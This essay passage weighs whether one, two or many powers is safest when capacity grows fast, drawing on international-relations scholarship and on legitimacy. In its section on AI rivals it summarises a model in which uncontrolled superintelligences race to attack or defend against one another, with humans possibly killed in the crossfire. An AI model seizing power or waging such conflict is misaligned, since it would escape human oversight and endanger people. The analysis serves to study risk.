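Extra rulers offer protection mainly because they can join forces against whoever tries to dominate. Whether this is enough depends on how far ahead the leader is and how fast everyone is growing. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of each of four rivals. If everyone's capacity doubles every six months, the leader has twice as much as any one rival but only half as much as all four together. If capacity doubles every two months, the same lead gives the leader eight times as much as each rival and twice as much as all four together.

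A leader with a smaller advantage might still win by growing faster. If it started with 1.5 times the capacity of each rival and doubled every 12 months while they doubled every 13, it would overtake the four combined after about 18 years, which would give them plenty of time to notice. Players in multiplayer strategy games usually see this kind of danger and gang up on the leader, often until there are two blocs of about equal strength. Such games reward relative power above everything else, so real rulers would have more room to compromise than players do, but also more reasons to stay out of someone else's fight.

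A coalition against the leader needs its members to trust each other, but the leader could offer one of them a share of the spoils, and each member would like the others to do the fighting. If the leader can wreck its rivals' computers in an hour, a coalition that takes weeks to negotiate would come too late. The rulers would need to agree in advance on what counts as an attack and how each will respond.

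A leader might also gain most of the resources in space without conquering anybody. If it controlled every launch from Earth, it could settle distant galaxies while its rivals stayed on Earth. On a linear view, this would be nearly the same as sole rule. The others would therefore have to treat a blockade of space as seriously as an invasion.

### One, two or many great powers

Scholars have long disagreed about how many great powers is safest. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that two were safer than several, because each knew who its main opponent was and neither depended much on allies. Deutsch and Singer argued the same year that several were safer. *The return of major power war*, an introduction to the subject from Queen Mary University of London, notes that the dispute continues even among realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power.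 The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, written for American policymakers in 2023, questions the common belief that many powers are more dangerous for the United States than two.

William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the world is most peaceful with a single great power, since nobody can hope to defeat it and it has good reason to calm quarrels among the rest. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, agrees that such a world cannot have a great-power war but disputes that it is peaceful. By his count, the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

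Monteiro traces these wars to the leading state's strategy. If it tries to preserve the existing order or change it in its own favour, it is likely to fight weaker states that resist. If it withdraws, the others may fight among themselves. In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) replies that the leading state's relations with other states are less hostile than Monteiro assumes, and that domestic politics affects which states it attacks.

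Monteiro's theory of a world with one great power does not cover a sole ruler. He stresses that such a world still has many independent states, some of which can deter the great power with nuclear weapons. If the great power could control how every other state behaved, the theory would no longer apply. The US wars in Iraq and Afghanistan are therefore better evidence about a strong leader among weaker rivals than about a ruler with no rivals.

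History offers little evidence for preferring any particular number of rulers, whether two or five, and the weapons they have probably matter more. The Cold War is the best-known case of two great powers at peace, but nuclear weapons may explain that peace just as well as the number of powers does. Scholars also count great powers differently. Monteiro saw one in 2011, while Motin (2024) counts three: the United States, China and Russia.

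### When the rivals are AI systems

The argument for having several powers is different if the powers are AI systems that no human controls. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this case in a draft about what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about 10% of them will be friendly, and humanity may be able to survive in a coalition with them.

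They tentatively conclude that several AI systems would be safer for humanity than one, unless lasting conflict among them is likely. A war between AI systems could kill humans even if none of the systems were hostile to humans. The break-even formula applies here too, with human survival as the measure of value. If humanity had a 10% chance of surviving under one AI, a 50% chance under several at peace and none if they fought, several would be better as long as the chance of war was below 80%.

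The argument is weaker for human rulers. Even a selfish human ruler would probably want some other people to live, so sole rule by a human is less likely to mean extinction. The argument also requires the friendly 10% of AI systems to be strong enough, and willing, to protect people from the other 90%. Similarly, if one ruler in ten cared about the public, the others might still treat most people badly because that ruler was too weak or unwilling to stop them.

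Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model how many AI systems will survive. The first to become powerful prepares an attack, and the second, which appears later, prepares a defence. The first wins if its attack is ready before the second's defence. If the second appears 60 days later and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, while the first needs 6 days to prepare its attack, the first wins easily. If the second appears after 15 days and still needs 3 days, but the attack takes 30, the defence is ready after 18 days and both survive.

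This part of the argument applies more easily to human rulers, since a faster rival could defeat them too. But the model assumes that the first AI will attack as soon as it can. A human ruler might hold back out of conscience or fear of nuclear retaliation, so several rulers could survive a delay that would be fatal in the model. Measures that make defence quicker would help more rulers survive and give each less reason to strike first.

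### Fairness and legitimacy

All these comparisons treat the number of rulers as a means to a better future. Many people instead object to sole rule because they think nobody is entitled to rule the world without the consent of the people in it. Forethought's model of moral diversity leaves this objection out, but Forethought adds that many ways of concentrating power, such as coups, are illegitimate.

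We could try to include fairness by giving peaceful pluralism a bonus. Adding 5 points to Vn in the first example raises the break-even probability from 33% to 43%. But a good enough future could still outweigh unfairness under this approach. Someone who thinks a coup is wrong in itself will not accept one because the plotters expect to raise the value of the future from 20% to 25%. For that person, legitimacy limits what anyone may do to improve the future, and no number in the formula can represent that limit.

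The objection that rule by one person is unfair also applies to rule by several. Five dictators who divided the world between them would have no more right to rule than one, and their subjects would have no more say. Fairness requires that ordinary people share in power, and the number of rulers is a poor measure of whether they do.

Accepting the risk of war is also somewhat unfair. With the first example's figures, the formula justifies up to a 33% chance of losing everything to raise the value of the future by 10 points. The people who would die in the war may never have agreed to this, and most of the benefit might go to people who don't yet exist. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would put different values into the formula. If Earth under one ruler would be 90% as good as possible, several rulers would make it 95%, and a war would leave nothing, the break-even probability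 of war would be only about 5%.

A shared project could avoid some of this conflict between peace and fairness. Because the first AGI project could become a world government, Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democracies run it rather than a company or a single country. Giving 100 million people a say, instead of one person, multiplies the number who share power by 100 million, while including all 8 billion people would multiply it by only another factor of 80. The coalition would offer other countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to attack.

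Leaving those countries out could itself be called unfair. Forethought replies that the United States is unlikely to accept a global democracy, and that including everyone might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with only 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But even if people outside the coalition were better governed as a result, they would still live under decisions they had not voted on or consented to.

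Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after a set number of years. This is attractive because several rulers who remain at peace can later agree to unite, whereas a sole ruler has little reason to create rivals. The commitment would be most useful if each member kept enough control over the AI to stop the others from ignoring it.
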